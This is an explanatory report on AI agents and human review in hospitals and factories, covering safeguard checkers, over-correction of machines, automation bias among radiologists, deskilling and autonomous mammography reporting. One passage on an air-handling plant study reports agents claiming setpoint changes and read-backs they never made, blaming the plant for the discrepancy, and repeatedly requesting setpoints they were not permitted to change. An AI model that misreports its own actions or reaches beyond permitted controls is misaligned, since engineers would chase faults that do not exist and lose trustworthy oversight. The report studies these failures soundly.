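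Half of the unnecessary blocks under the fixed rules came from one cautious rule, which rejected any status claim that the designers had written no check for. Most of these were claims that the work was complete. The checker was also strict, letting through only 16 or 17 of 20 correct action sequences in trials before the main study.

Any such check also produces a larger share of false alarms when errors are rare, just as screening does. In an example with invented rates, 10 of 100 writes are wrong, and the checker blocks 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. It blocks 8 wrong writes and 18 right ones, so 69% of its blocks are unnecessary.

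In the simulation, an unnecessary block did little harm because the agent could rewrite the entry and try again. In one episode, though, the safeguards unnecessarily blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times. The agent then asked for clarification and finished. The episode counted as free of serious errors, even though the summary never reached the record. In a hospital, a person would have to resolve such cases.

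Eminovic and colleagues reran two of the agents with a stronger checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Serious errors occurred in 18.2% of episodes, compared with 16.1% with Gemma as the checker and 19.8% with fixed rules alone. Sonnet blocked far fewer actions than Gemma (135 vs. 240), but a similar share of its blocks were justified (28% vs. 32%).

The researchers suggest that the remaining errors come from misleading material that looks well supported. The checker reads the same documents as the agent, so a plausible letter can mislead both. This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Each of the two agents had only one run with Sonnet, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.3 points fewer errors to 8.4 points more. The team had also settled on the checker's instructions while working with Gemma, so the instructions may suit Sonnet less well.

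The researchers built many of the simulation's scenarios around a trap, so 19.4% is not an estimate of how often an agent would make a serious error in ordinary work. The test used only text, so it can't measure the errors an agent could add by reading scans. No independent radiologist checked how the program scored the agents' entries. The team ran the commercial agents only once at each level of protection. The two agents it ran three times gave the same result in only about 88% of episodes, so another run of the commercial agents would probably change some of their results.

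### How correcting errors can create more of them

A factory agent can do damage even when each of its measurements is accurate. The statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this with a funnel. As the Deming Institute describes it, someone drops a marble through the funnel at a target on a sheet of paper, and the marble never stops in quite the same place twice. People naturally respond by moving the funnel after each drop to cancel the last error, which makes the results worse.

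Suppose a machine places components on a circuit board. Its setting is $m_k$ micrometres from the ideal when it places component $k$, and chance adds an error $e_k$. The component's distance from its target is then

$$x_k = m_k + e_k$$

The chance errors are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$. If the machine is well set ($m = 0$) and the agent leaves it alone, the variance of the positions is simply $\sigma^2$. Now suppose the agent corrects each deviation in full, by moving the setting the same distance in the opposite direction:

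$$m_{k+1} = m_k - x_k = -e_k$$

The next component lands at

$$x_{k+1} = e_{k+1} - e_k \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{variance} = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$$

Each component now has its own chance error minus the previous component's. If the camera's measurement is also wrong, the agent carries that error into the machine setting, which raises the variance further.

Doubling the variance much more than doubles the number of rejects. If $\sigma$ is 10 micrometres, the tolerance is ±30 micrometres and the errors are normally distributed, an untouched machine puts about 0.27% of components out of tolerance. With full corrections, the share is about 3.4%, more than twelve times as high.

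Waiting for an alarm before correcting is safer, but the alarm can be false. If a component lands 32 micrometres to the right purely by chance and the agent moves the machine 32 micrometres to the left, the next component has about a 58% chance of being out of tolerance. In *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), an agent that monitors machines raised one false alarm in 20 tests on mostly healthy signals. At that rate, hourly checks would give about one false alarm a day per machine. This may be tolerable if the agent only notifies an engineer, but an agent that adjusts the machine after every alarm could cause more defects than it prevents.

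People make the same mistake. The Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* describes a classroom version with a toy catapult. The volunteers' shots varied most when they adjusted their aim as they went along, and less when they kept the catapult still and launched it the same way each time.

But leaving the machine alone isn't always right. *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* (Macgregor, 1990) objects that the conditions for Deming's result don't often occur in continuous process industries, where automatic control has worked very well for decades. If wear moves the placement machine another micrometre off target with every component, half of its output will be out of tolerance after 30 components. Full corrections would keep the average error to about one micrometre.

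Smaller corrections are a compromise. If the agent corrects only a fraction $\lambda$ of each deviation, the same algebra gives a long-run variance of

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{2 - \lambda}$$

for a stable machine. Correcting 20% each time raises the variance by only 11%, and the machine can still follow a slow drift.

To choose well, the agent has to know whether the process has changed. It needs the previous few hundred measurements for that, because a single picture of a crooked component isn't enough. An agent that looks for the root cause of every defect is at particular risk of misjudging this, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for a deviation that happened by chance. The agent may also have difficulty getting the size of a correction right. *Hybrid Reasoning for Perception, Explanation, and Autonomous Action in Manufacturing* (2025) identifies predicting a continuous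 quantity, in this case a 3D printer's flow rate, as a key weakness of current vision-language models.

### Agents at the controls

A limited search found no published test of an agent that inspected products on a working production line and then changed the line's settings. The closest live test used an air-handling plant of the type used for industrial dry rooms. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) asked agents to bring the air's moisture or temperature into a target range by changing one setpoint, the value the plant's controller is set to maintain.

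Every command went through a separate safety program. It checked that the agent was allowed to change that setpoint, that the value was in range, that nobody had recently adjusted the plant by hand, and that the change wasn't too large or too soon after the last one. Then it made the change, read the value back and recorded it.

The agents reached the target range in 12 of 14 runs. The safety program refused 25 of their 61 commands. Fifteen of those commands were for setpoints other than the one the agents were permitted to change, and the researchers had deliberately not told them which one that was. Eleven of the 15 were for the chilled-water temperature, which the plant's guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply air. Nine other refused commands exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. One run ended after five refusals in a row because the agent kept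 asking for more.

The agents' reports were less reliable than their control of the plant. In at least four of the 14 runs, the agents reported changes they hadn't made. In one run, the agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, and claimed to have read back the values for four of them. Twice it found that the setpoint hadn't moved, and both times it attributed the difference to the plant. An engineer who believed these reports might have looked for a faulty valve. Joo and Kim conclude that the safety program's log should be the official record.

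Some developers test each change in a simulation before applying it. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), one agent proposes a response to a fault, another runs it in a simulation, and a third decides whether it is safe enough for the real plant. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a similar filter for machines that process material from one roll to another. In that system, an agent makes adjustments because the real machine behaves differently from the simulation, but the filter tests those adjustments in the simulation. The filter can stop an obviously dangerous change, but it could miss a danger that arises from the difference between the machine and the simulation.

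The closest thing to a test of agents acting on their own inspections comes from 3D printing. *AI Agentic Selective Laser Sintering Process Optimization* (2026) describes an earlier system, LLM-3D Print, in which a camera photographs each printed layer and agents running on GPT-4o look for defects and change the settings for later layers. Samples made with the system withstood up to five times the load of those made without it, but this result doesn't show how many of the changes were necessary. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) gives agents a harder problem in a simulated factory. A machine fails without an error message, and the agents have to infer the fault from failed inspections and reroute production.

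Work orders send a technician to a machine. The search found tests of advice about work orders, but no tests of agents that opened them in a live system. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) tested an agent on 36 tasks, such as summarising old work orders and recommending new ones, using past records from industrial chillers. On a single attempt, the agent completed 72% of the tasks with one language model and 56% with another. Many of the failures were programming errors, which are easy to notice. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests maintenance recommendations mainly through multiple-choice questions.

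A factory could fill this gap by testing an agent on a copy of its maintenance system. It could give the agent 200 past alarms, half of them false, and count the necessary, unnecessary and duplicate work orders it opened, as well as the orders it reported but never opened. An unnecessary order wastes an hour of a technician's time. If the agent reports an order it never opened, nobody goes to the machine, but the people responsible for it think someone has.

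## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of an AI system's mistakes, but they often accept others that they would have avoided working alone. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. In one mammography test, the typical reader found 71% of a group of cancers without AI, but only 39% when using software that had missed them all. Yet in the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, screening with AI found a larger share of cancers than screening without it. Much of the difference between these results comes from how often the AI is wrong and what the reviewer can check.

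### How often people err on their own

*RadCLARE* cites estimates that US radiologists make errors in 3–5% of their daily work, and that up to 10–15% of reports contain an error. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, includes results from a large study of chest X-ray reports. Reviewers in that study judged that radiologists' reports left out a finding in 17.8% of ratings and included a false one in 9.7%. They accepted the radiologists' reports in 73.3% of ratings and AI reports in 70.5%. The study counted repeated ratings of the same cases, so these percentages are not shares of patients.

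Screening programmes can count misses more directly, by following women until a cancer appears. In Germany, where two radiologists read each mammogram, the national programme detected 69.9–71.7% of cancers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Many of the others were probably not visible on the mammogram. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) found that in a Swiss programme, 37 of 119 cancers diagnosed between screening rounds had left visible signs on the earlier mammogram. If the same share applied in Germany, two readers would overlook about nine visible cancers out of every 100 cancers that develop. This estimate is rough, and signs are easier to see when the reader knows that a cancer followed.

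People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. In the experiment by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed far more cancers in routine work than in the laboratory, where half the cases had cancer. Jeremy Wolfe, who worked on that experiment, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that using software to remove half the cases would only raise the prevalence of cancer from 0.4% to 0.8%. The same problem may affect people who check AI output, because better systems make fewer mistakes, and rarer mistakes may be harder to notice.

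Session length also matters, because people watching for rare signals tend to detect fewer of them over time. None of the experiments below measured this over a working shift.

There is much less evidence from factories. In a test at a Siemens factory, workers who had an AI score still missed 18% of defective circuit boards. The test had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how many the workers would have missed on their own.

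### What a wrong suggestion does to a reader

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were deliberately wrong.

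| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the very experienced radiologists still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show how they would have rated the same mammograms without a suggestion, because they had one for every case. A wrong rating may be only one category away from the right one, so it isn't necessarily a missed cancer. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI system, so, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI.

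A newer experiment tested readers on real mistakes made by a commercial AI product. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme interpret 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with it. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The test included 14 cancers that the software had missed. Median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to between five and six.

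The test also included 14 normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, and on these the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, where the software marked three areas but gave them suspicion scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something as suspicious without AI, but only two did so with it. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, the readers' trust in the software was good for this patient but bad for those whose cancers it missed.

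Eye-tracking showed that readers looked around slightly less on the missed cancers, with 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, thinks this explains the misses, writing in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the visual search itself contracted. But a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain why readers lost almost half the detections. Some may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it.

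False alarms seem easier for experts to resist. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine radiologists on 20 scans of the brain's arteries, some of which had false AI findings. On those scans, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. An expert can examine a false alarm and disagree with it, but when the software misses something, the reader has to search the whole image to find it.

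People can be misled just as easily by advice they think came from another person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it had. A hospital therefore can't expect to solve the problem by hiding which drafts a machine wrote.

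### The same test in a factory and a clinic

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, ran almost the same experiment in factory inspection and medical imaging. At Siemens in Zug, Switzerland, 48 workers inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In an online test, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had one. Everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100, and about half also saw a heatmap colouring the areas the AI flagged as suspicious.

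| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Abnormal cases found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI results followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI results overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The workers' main problem was overruling the AI when it was right, the opposite of automation bias. The published rates imply that the AI was wrong on five of the 200 boards. Workers who saw only the AI's score overruled about 13 correct results on average and accepted less than one wrong result, so they would have made fewer errors by always following the AI. Workers who also saw heatmaps averaged about three errors in total, fewer than the AI's five.

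Radiologists also made more errors than the AI, about 14 in 50 with the score alone and 10 with the heatmap, compared with the AI's five. But nearly all of the radiologists' errors were false alarms. They found 90.4% of the lesions, while the AI found five of the seven (71%). Radiologists may accept many false alarms to avoid missing a cancer, and counting both kinds of error equally makes this caution look like poor judgement.

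Heatmaps made the workers better at overruling wrong results, but the radiologists overruled wrong results slightly less often with heatmaps. One plausible reason is that a worker knows what the board should look like. If the heatmap highlights a component that is clearly in place, the worker can dismiss the alert at once. A radiologist who sees a highlighted shadow still has to decide what the shadow is. When the AI misses a lesion, its heatmap may also draw the radiologist's attention elsewhere. The experiment didn't test these explanations, and the results for wrong predictions come from only five images in each setting.

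The tests also differed from ordinary work. Abnormal cases made up 14% of the images in both, far more than in screening or on most production lines. The factory test lasted 35 minutes at most, and Senoner and colleagues excluded six workers who didn't finish in time.

### What happens when radiologists edit drafts

A radiologist reviewing a draft report has to check each statement and notice anything missing. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) tested simulated AI drafts with three radiologists. The researchers used GPT-4 to write the drafts and planted one to three errors in half of them. The drafts cut the average reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds, with no statistically significant difference in clinically significant errors. But with only three readers, the experiment could easily have missed a real increase in errors.

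Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence from clinical practice in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*. At a 12-hospital network, they compared 11,980 X-ray reports written from AI drafts with the same number written before the drafts were available. Average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in accuracy.

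The radiologists edited the drafts before signing them. For a typical chest X-ray, their changes amounted to about 31% of the words in the draft, and for other X-rays 63%. Some of these changes were presumably stylistic. The radiologists later issued corrections or additions to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of the earlier ones, but an error is corrected only if someone notices it.

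These results are reassuring about large effects but are weaker evidence about rare, serious mistakes, because only 400 of the reviewed reports had used a draft. If drafts had caused a dangerous new error in 1% of reports, the sample would have contained about four such errors. In a separate part of the study, the system failed to flag nine of 33 urgent, unexpected cases of pneumothorax (air around the lung). Radiologists described most of those nine as small or uncertain, while the drafts reported no significant pneumothorax. Only a limited group of radiologists could see the drafts, so we don't know whether someone editing one would have found the air.

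Trust can also change with use. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a study of 756 chest X-rays in which five radiologists accepted a growing share of drafts without edits. The researchers took this as a sign of growing confidence. If the model stayed the same, the change came from the readers, who may have learned which drafts were safe to accept or may have been checking less carefully. A department that sees the same trend should compare a sample of unedited reports with fresh readings of the images.

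### How much weak review costs

Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 draft reports, and 200 of them contain a serious mistake. A reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes leaves 40 in the signed reports. A reviewer who is swayed by the drafts and catches only 40% leaves 120. In the second case, 1.2% of the signed reports are wrong, which might look good on a monthly summary even though the reviewer missed most of the mistakes.

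Whether the drafts do more harm than good depends on the other 9,800. Suppose the radiologist would have got 80% of the 200 difficult cases right without any draft. The drafts then cause 80 extra errors. But some of the correct drafts will include a finding that the radiologist would have missed. If $g$ is the share of correct drafts that prevent an error in this way, the drafts reduce the total number of errors when

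$$9{,}800 \times g > 200 \times (0.80 - 0.40) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g > 0.8\%$$

Now suppose that 3,000 of the drafts were wrong, or 30%, as in the main part of the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The correct drafts would then have to prevent an error about 17% of the time. Taib and colleagues chose a test set in which the software was wrong even more often, on 28 of 60 cases. Such tests are good for measuring how strongly a mistake affects people, but they can't show whether a product does more harm than good in routine use.

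The calculation also gives every error the same weight. If the drafts prevent 100 missed arthritis findings but cause 80 missed cancers, patients are worse off.

### Why people with AI sometimes do better

MASAI measured the overall result, which was higher sensitivity with AI at the same specificity. Gommers and colleagues found the improvement in invasive cancers but not in cancers still confined to where they started. This makes it less likely that the extra detections were mostly harmless, since confined cancers are more likely never to cause trouble. The AI group also had fewer invasive cancers between screening rounds, 75 compared with 89, though the trial wasn't designed to test that difference.

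MASAI's readers may have been just as vulnerable to the software's misses as the readers in Nottingham, where Taib's team works. The trial couldn't show this, because the AI also helped them find other cancers. The riskiest exams also got a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read exams with an AI score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. If the AI misled the first reader of a high-risk exam, the second could correct the mistake, whereas a radiologist editing a draft alone has no second reader.

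Other results agree with MASAI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and distinguished cancers from normal exams better with AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found that 76 of 87 studies comparing people with and without AI had positive results. The successful systems tended to be accurate and to compensate for human weaknesses. Frequent false alarms and software that didn't fit the normal workflow made results worse. Studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published, so 76 out of 87 probably overstates how often AI helps.

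Less experienced people seem to gain most when the AI is right and lose most when it is wrong. Pesapane mentions a study from July 2026 in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. But inexperienced readers were the most easily misled in both the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues and the aneurysm test. A hospital that gives AI drafts to junior doctors because they benefit most may also need senior doctors to check the results.

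### Do people lose skill when AI helps them?

Even if AI improves today's decisions, people could become worse at the task and less able to notice when the AI fails. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths called polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI that marks possible polyps. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of cases before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop.

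Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the researchers told The Hospitalist that they saw the decline in several centres and among most of the doctors. But the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if they had never used the AI.

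A more recent Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
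|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors' detection rate appeared to improve after the AI phase, but the gain almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between the doctors. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the AI phase were 0.93 times their odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval is consistent with a modest loss of skill, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The two studies counted different things, so the comparison isn't exact.

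Both studies included few doctors, and three of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Some evidence also suggests that AI can help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. However, the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

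Neither result transfers easily to radiologists or factory inspectors. A doctor doing a colonoscopy steers the camera while searching, and AI could change how carefully they steer, whereas a radiologist receives a finished scan. Radiologists who edit drafts for years may lose the ability to write a full interpretation without one, and neither study measured that skill.

### Which remedies have evidence?

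**Reading before seeing the output.** Pesapane recommends that radiologists form their own opinion before opening the AI's result, and calls this the cheapest protection available. His article is an opinion piece, but the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD provides some support. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any exam with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this arrangement outperformed the conventional one. The trial tested a whole system with an extra reader, so it doesn't show how much reading order contributed. None of the factory evidence here tests reading order.

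If radiologists read every image before seeing the draft report, they would use up much of the time that the draft saves. A department could instead hide the draft at first in a random one in ten cases. This would also produce a steady record of what radiologists find on their own, to compare with the drafts.

**Showing reviewers where the AI looked, or how sure it is,** has had mixed results in tests across the two settings. Heatmaps helped the Siemens workers overrule the AI's mistakes but did not help the radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes another study in which a deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When the AI also gave explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. In an interview with the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested showing the probability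 of each output. A number may not be enough, since the Siemens workers who saw only a score did worse than the AI alone.

If a second program disagrees with a sentence in a draft, the software could highlight it for the radiologist. RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* covers tests of how well language models find errors in chest X-ray reports, but the tests didn't measure whether radiologists made better corrections. Errors in finalised reports fell after RadCLARE's checker was introduced, though the before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Both sources concern clinics, not factories. Radiologists may also assume that sentences without a highlight are safe, as the mammography readers seem to have done with areas the software hadn't marked. Neither source measured this risk.

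Researchers have planted errors in radiology to measure how people review, but none of the experiments described here tested whether regular planting makes reviewers more careful. A department could at least use it to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. If they catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 26% and 55%, which is precise enough to distinguish a weak review from a catch rate of 80%.

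Planting wrong drafts might also make mistakes less rare. Raising the share of wrong drafts from 2% to 4% in the example of 10,000 reports would require about 208 extra wrong drafts. At the 160 seconds per report that Huang and colleagues measured, radiologists would spend about nine hours on them, compared with the roughly 80 hours they save by using drafts. A factory can plant defective parts in the same way.

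**Limiting workload and rotating people.** None of the experiments compared workloads, shift lengths or rotation schedules, so the case for limits is indirect. A heavier workload is one possible explanation for the Polish colonoscopy results, and in the UK mammography test, readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more AI marks, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none. If managers assign more scans because drafting is faster, radiologists may lose the time they need for checking. A factory could test rotation more easily than a hospital, by moving inspectors to another task every 30 minutes on half its shifts and planting the same number of defects during every shift.

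**Practising without AI.** The Norwegian trial suggests that doctors can return to working without AI with no large loss, but it didn't compare doctors who regularly practised without AI with doctors who never did. No one in the factory test did the task without AI. The cases a radiologist reads before seeing the draft could double as practice, and the patient would still benefit from the AI's findings afterwards.

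## When can a system be allowed to decide without a person?

Human review takes time and lets some of the machine's mistakes through, so a few organisations have started to skip it for the cases their software rates as easiest. Whether this is safe depends on how many errors those cases contain and how soon someone would notice an increase. In Europe, Vara's breast-screening software is now allowed to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. GSK, which makes drugs and vaccines, records most of its bacterial counts without a person checking them. Neither Vara's main study nor GSK's paper gives an error rate for cases that nobody reviewed.

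A handover rule usually compares a score with a cut-off. If $s$ is the suspicion score for a case and $t$ is the cut-off, the system decides alone when $s < t$. Two quantities then matter:

$$\text{automatic share} = P(s < t), \qquad \text{error rate among automatic cases} = P(\text{abnormal} \mid s < t)$$

Raising the cut-off increases the share of cases the system decides without a person, and normally the error rate too. In an invented example, a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 600 have cancer.

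| Exams reported automatically | Cancers among them | Cancers per 10,000 automatic exams | Cancers per 10,000 newly added exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 10 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 40 | 5 | 15 |

The last column is the most useful for choosing a cut-off. The 20,000 exams added between 60% and 80% contain 30 of the 40 cancers missed at 80%. The average at 80%, 5 per 10,000, may sound acceptable because it also includes the earlier exams, where fewer cancers were missed.

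Reviewing a case is worthwhile when

$$p \times c \times H > R$$

where $p$ is the chance that the case is abnormal, $c$ the chance that the reviewer would find the abnormality, $H$ the harm of missing it, and $R$ the cost of the review, including needless follow-up tests. A factory can let its system pass cosmetic scratches at a much higher $p$ than a hospital could accept for cancer. Reviewers also miss things, so $c$ is below 1 and a review is worth less than it appears.

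A rule can also use an estimate of how reliable the software's reading is. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes such a rule for mammograms, with a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%, meaning that 94.6% of the exams it called normal really were. In ordinary screening, calling every exam normal would give a higher negative predictive value, so the test must have contained far more cancers than a clinic sees, and a clinic couldn't simply copy the rule's cut-off.

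### Vara's cut-off

Vara's software gives each exam a score between 0 and 1, using earlier mammograms where they exist, and tags low-scoring exams as normal. Ridley reported in *Radiologists and AI* that researchers from Vara and two hospitals had already tried this kind of rule on nearly 1.2 million stored mammograms from Germany. Vara's CE certificate of September 2026 covers only organised screening. At least one radiologist must still read every exam that the software doesn't classify as clearly normal, according to VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026).

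The main evidence comes from PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). Two radiologists read each exam, and each could choose whether to use Vara's viewer. The exam counted in the AI group if at least one of them used it.

The viewer had two features with separate cut-offs, which the developers had set using older German data. One tagged about 60% of exams as normal. The other, the "safety net", picked out the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these exams unsuspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area.

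After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. They recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group for further tests. But most of the difference in cancers found came from the safety net, the extra check on suspicious exams, which alone led to 204 diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women. The results are therefore good evidence for giving radiologists that check, but much weaker evidence for leaving normal exams unread.

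The results for the 262,055 exams tagged normal, 56.7% of the total, are more relevant. Radiologists found 45 cancers among them, or one in about 5,800 exams, compared with one in 70 among the rest. If each reading took 39 seconds, the average for normal-tagged exams in the AI group, the two radiologists together spent about 126 hours on these exams for every cancer they found. They also recalled about 67 women without a cancer diagnosis for each one with cancer.

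Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams the AI had tagged as normal. The AI group's cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, down from 17.6%, and its recall rate would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower.

### What PRAIM didn't test

That calculation is the closest PRAIM evidence to the newly certified use. In the study itself, radiologists read every exam, a difference that The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* also points out. The calculation also assumes that two radiologists read the other exams, while the certificate requires only one.

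PRAIM wasn't randomised either. Some radiologists read the normal-tagged exams in Vara's viewer and switched to other software for the difficult ones, which put more cancers in the control group. The researchers learned about this from conversations with users and had to replace their planned analysis. Their adjustment held up in several checks, but a randomised trial wouldn't have needed it. Vara funded the study, as MedTech Dive notes, and Vara's chief technology officer is one of the authors.

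The 45 cancers are also only the ones that a radiologist noticed. PRAIM has no results yet for interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. If Germany's screening programme finds about 70% of cancers, as its national figures suggest, roughly 1,200 more would appear among these women before their next exam. Some of those cancers probably followed exams tagged as normal. *AI is finding cancer tumors faster* (Green Prophet, 2026) describes a study in which an AI system gave its highest risk scores to only 39.4% of women on their last mammogram before an interval cancer.

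Radiologists missed the interval cancers too, so leaving those exams unread would have made no difference to the women, unless the tag made radiologists less careful. It may have, because radiologists found only 1.3 cancers per 10,000 normal-tagged exams in the AI group, compared with 2.3 in the control group. Chance or differences between the groups could also explain this. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may reduce false recalls through automation bias, and the same bias could hide cancers. Follow-up of the women whose exams carried the tag should help show whether it led radiologists to miss cancers.

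### Radiologists' objections and the shortage of readers

In 2020, two US radiology societies asked the FDA to hold off on AI that works without a radiologist. They argued that nobody had tested such systems enough (*Radiology Leaders Urge Proceeding with Caution with Autonomous AI*, Diagnostic Imaging, 2020) and that there were no research-based criteria for ensuring that a system would work at other sites (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*).

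PRAIM and the MASAI trial have since weakened the first objection, but the second still applies. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography software on 9,266 live cases at 12 NHS sites in Britain, in which the software's output did not affect care. On stored mammograms, the software had found more cancers than the first radiologist, with similar specificity. On the live cases, the distribution of the data had shifted enough that the researchers had to reset the threshold. If a site had been using the old threshold to report exams that no radiologist read, its miss rate could have changed without anyone noticing.

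Other objections are about which work people should keep. In *AI Reads First*, Blackstone (2026) answers two radiologists who want AI to take over their paperwork but not the reading, saying that "paperwork never missed a cancer". She is right that misread images cause harm, but the Swedish trial she relies on, MASAI, supports AI combined with a human reader.

Vara's main reply is that there aren't enough radiologists. Vara says that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal and that programmes have two people read each one. The workload is also growing. German health insurance will cover screening from age 45, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Mammografie-Screening künftig ab 45 Jahren Kassenleistung* (2026). If exams would otherwise wait weeks for a radiologist, automatic reporting may be safer.

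The shortage doesn't show that programmes have to leave exams unread by a person, though, because other arrangements also save a lot of reading. The last two rows of this table assume that the software tags 60% of exams as normal, and all the figures leave out meetings about disputed cases.

| Arrangement | Human readings per 100 exams | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read every exam | 200 | Current standard in many European programmes |
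| AI chooses one reader or two | About 112 | Randomised trial (MASAI) |
| AI replaces the second reader | 100 | UK trial under way |
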